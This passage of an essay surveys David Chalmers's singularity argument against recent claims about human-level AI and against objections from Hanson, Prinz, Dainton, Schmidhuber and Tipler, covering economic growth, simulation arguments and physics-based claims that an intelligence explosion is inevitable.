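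In 2010 Chalmers said he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades. Little more than half that time has passed, and AI has arguably reached human level in intellectual work. In February 2026, Chen, Belkin and colleagues argued in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that the evidence for human-level AI was clear. They use three levels of evidence, as Erika Johnson of the University of California, San Diego, explains. The lowest includes basic literacy and adequate conversation. The next requires gold medals at academic olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields. The highest requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, which few people ever make. They judged that the leading language models had reached the first two levels. AI's part in proving the local smoothing conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis that autumn is evidence for the third,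 at least in mathematics.

Theoretical physics provides a more systematic test. In *TheoPhysEval* (October 2026), Chandra and colleagues gave AI agents 50 unpublished research calculations, which would typically take a world expert up to about a day each. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the final answers right, at an average cost of less than three dollars each. Several of its answers were initially marked wrong, but the model had found errors in the human solutions.

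All these problems were well defined, so the test did not measure whether an AI can choose a good question. Skill at physics also does not show that a system can learn a new job over several months, or do any of the physical work that most people can. Genewein and colleagues, writing in the same year, still place human-level AI in the future, though perhaps within a decade. Much of this disagreement is about what counts as human-level AI.

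Chalmers compares AI with an average human and judges it by behaviour, so it doesn't matter to his argument that language models work very differently from brains. His first premise is already true if the standard is most intellectual tasks that people can do at a desk, but not yet if it is everything a person can do. Even under the stricter standard, none of the objections from 2012 gives a good reason to expect it to take centuries.

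Engineers got this far through machine learning, without emulating a human brain or rerunning evolution. They also had no complete theory of human psychology, which Aleksander thought they would need, at least for going beyond human intelligence. How lucky evolution was matters much less once engineers have succeeded by another method. Machine learning also supports Chalmers's second premise, because engineers can extend it more readily than emulation. It makes the first inhabitants of Hutter's virtual world more likely to be trained networks than uploaded people, though Hutter expected many of his points to hold either way.

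The uneven abilities of these systems recall a suggestion by the philosopher Ned Block. According to Brown, Block told Chalmers that human intelligence might be a disparate "bag of tricks" that would not explode. But Chalmers has a version of the argument that does not rely on intelligence, and it allows for that possibility because it needs only one ability that amplifies itself and another that increases with it.

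### Whether ordinary growth would do the same

Robin Hanson accepted Chalmers's conclusion but thought it too weak to be significant, because ordinary progress would eventually produce superintelligence anyway. He pointed to the Flynn effect in IQ scores and to the growth of culture and the economy.

Chalmers answered that Hanson had ignored time. Three points a decade comes to 90 points in 300 years, which would raise the average score from 100 to 190. If scores follow the usual bell curve, only about eight of the eight billion people alive today would score that high. A mind at that level is roughly AI+, but it is nowhere near as far beyond us as we are beyond mice.

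Economic growth gives Hanson a better case. He observed that over the last 100,000 years, humanity's collective abilities had risen by something like the difference between a mouse and a person. Chalmers objected that Hanson had given no argument for expecting another such rise within a few centuries. But Hanson's own growth estimates suggest one. By those figures, the world economy doubled fewer than thirty times in those 100,000 years, and at its present pace it would double twenty more times in the next 300 years.

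Continued economic growth helps Hanson's case only if a whole civilisation can count as superintelligent. An economy a million times larger than today's need not contain anyone more intelligent than the people alive now, and Chalmers's conclusion is about individual systems. Growth also probably could not continue at this pace for three centuries without AI. If AI sustains it, ordinary growth is not really an alternative to Chalmers's prediction.

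Hanson also thought that conflicts between people and more capable machines would be like those between generations, and that contracts could settle them. Older generations already pay younger ones to look after their interests. Chalmers replied that people might have too little to offer, and that much more powerful machines might have little reason to respect human law. Hutter's scenario adds a further difficulty, because if the insiders run a million times faster than people, a ten-year contract would bind them for ten million years of their own time.

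McDermott and Dennett suggested that other dangers deserve more attention, such as environmental catastrophe followed by nuclear war, or society's dependence on the internet. Chalmers replied that the singularity can be an important topic even if others are more important. He thought even a 1% chance of a singularity within a century would justify having at least a hundred people think hard about it.

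### Whether people are already simulated

The philosopher Jesse Prinz predicted that superintelligent beings would stop the explosion by destroying us before we could build AI++ and become a threat to them. He drew on Bostrom's simulation argument, which says that if advanced civilisations run huge numbers of simulations containing people like us, most people with experiences like ours are simulated. Prinz reasoned that if a singularity is likely, it has therefore probably happened already, and superintelligent beings created us.

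Chalmers had some sympathy for Bostrom's argument but thought most simulations would run unobserved. Superintelligent beings might start millions at once, leave them running overnight and collect the statistics in the morning. A simulated society could hardly threaten creators who never looked at it, particularly if they had guarded against leaks. An intelligence explosion in such a simulation would be like Hutter's scenario, except that no outsiders would be watching.

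This gives the creators less reason to stop the simulation out of fear, but they might also want to save money. A society that builds ever more computers could become expensive to simulate, and a program can stop automatically when it exceeds its budget, even if nobody is watching. Chalmers could count this as a defeater, since his defeaters include shortages of resources.

In the discussion Brown describes, Prinz also called human extinction likelier than a singularity, mentioning pandemics, alien attack and a depressed teenager with a miniature nuclear weapon. These are all defeaters, and Chalmers's conclusion holds only if there are none, so they don't contradict it. But the likelier they are, the less we can learn from his conclusion about what will happen.

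In *On singularities and simulations*, Dainton (2012) also takes seriously the possibility that we are simulated and considers the ethics of creating simulated lives. Future AIs might create such lives for research or entertainment. A speed explosion would make any wrong in creating them much greater, because at a millionfold speed-up each inhabitant would live through a million years for every year outside.

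Dainton disagrees with Chalmers about whether a simulated world is real. Chalmers holds that if we live in a simulation, tables and chairs still exist but ultimately consist of computation. Dainton objects that computation alone can't produce real space. Two neighbouring houses in a virtual world, for example, may be stored at opposite ends of a data centre. Chalmers calls this the best way to resist his view, but points out that relativity and quantum mechanics already cast doubt on our intuitive idea of space. If physicists can apply the word "space" to whatever plays the right role in their theories, the inhabitants of a virtual world can do the same. The inhabitants' mathematics and inventions would be equally impressive whether Dainton or Chalmers is right.

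### Claims that an explosion is near or inevitable

Schmidhuber thought people should stop discussing the singularity so abstractly, because AI research had nearly reached it. He pointed to his Gödel machines, programs that can rewrite any part of their own code once they prove the change is an improvement. Chalmers was wary of AI researchers' bold claims about their own inventions and noted that working versions of these machines lagged far behind the theory. He asked for evidence that a version capable of causing an intelligence explosion could be built within a century.

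Schmidhuber was closer than Chalmers on the pace of AI, but not on the method. Today's leading systems are neural networks, which engineers improve by training and testing. Nobody can prove in advance that a change to such a network will make it better in general, so a machine that required a proof before each change might never change anything important.

Tipler (2012), in *Inevitable Existence and Inevitable Goodness of the Singularity*, makes the most ambitious claim, that the laws of physics require a singularity. As Chalmers summarises it, the argument runs:

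1. If the universe expanded forever, black holes would evaporate, which would violate unitarity, the rule in quantum mechanics that information is never lost.
2. So the universe must eventually collapse.
3. The collapse would violate the second law of thermodynamics unless there were no event horizons, like those around black holes.
4. Removing the horizons requires an infinite series of "Kasner crushings", in which the universe contracts unevenly.
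5. Only intelligent beings could bring these about, and carbon-based life could not survive so close to the end.
6. So there must be artificial intelligence.

Tipler adds that science has a built-in ethical system that would prevent AIs from destroying humanity. Chalmers said he lacked the expertise to assess the physics, but he expected most physicists to question several steps, including the claim that evaporating black holes violate unitarity. A future collapse of the universe is also hard to reconcile with the accelerating expansion from which Krauss and Starkman derived their limit on computation.

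Chalmers also doubted the last two steps. A natural form of life that isn't based on carbon might be enough, or an AI no more intelligent than people. Tipler answers the second doubt in *Is the Omega Point Ironic Science?*, a later statement on the science writer John Horgan's website. He argues that intelligence must grow without limit if life is to survive the collapse, and that almost all the computation will happen when the universe is smaller than the Planck length, about 10⁻³⁵ metres. This would be a singularity in Hutter's strict sense.

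Even if Tipler were right, the universe would need such minds only near its end, many billions of years from now, and they could come from another planet. His argument therefore gives no reason to expect an intelligence explosion on Earth within centuries.
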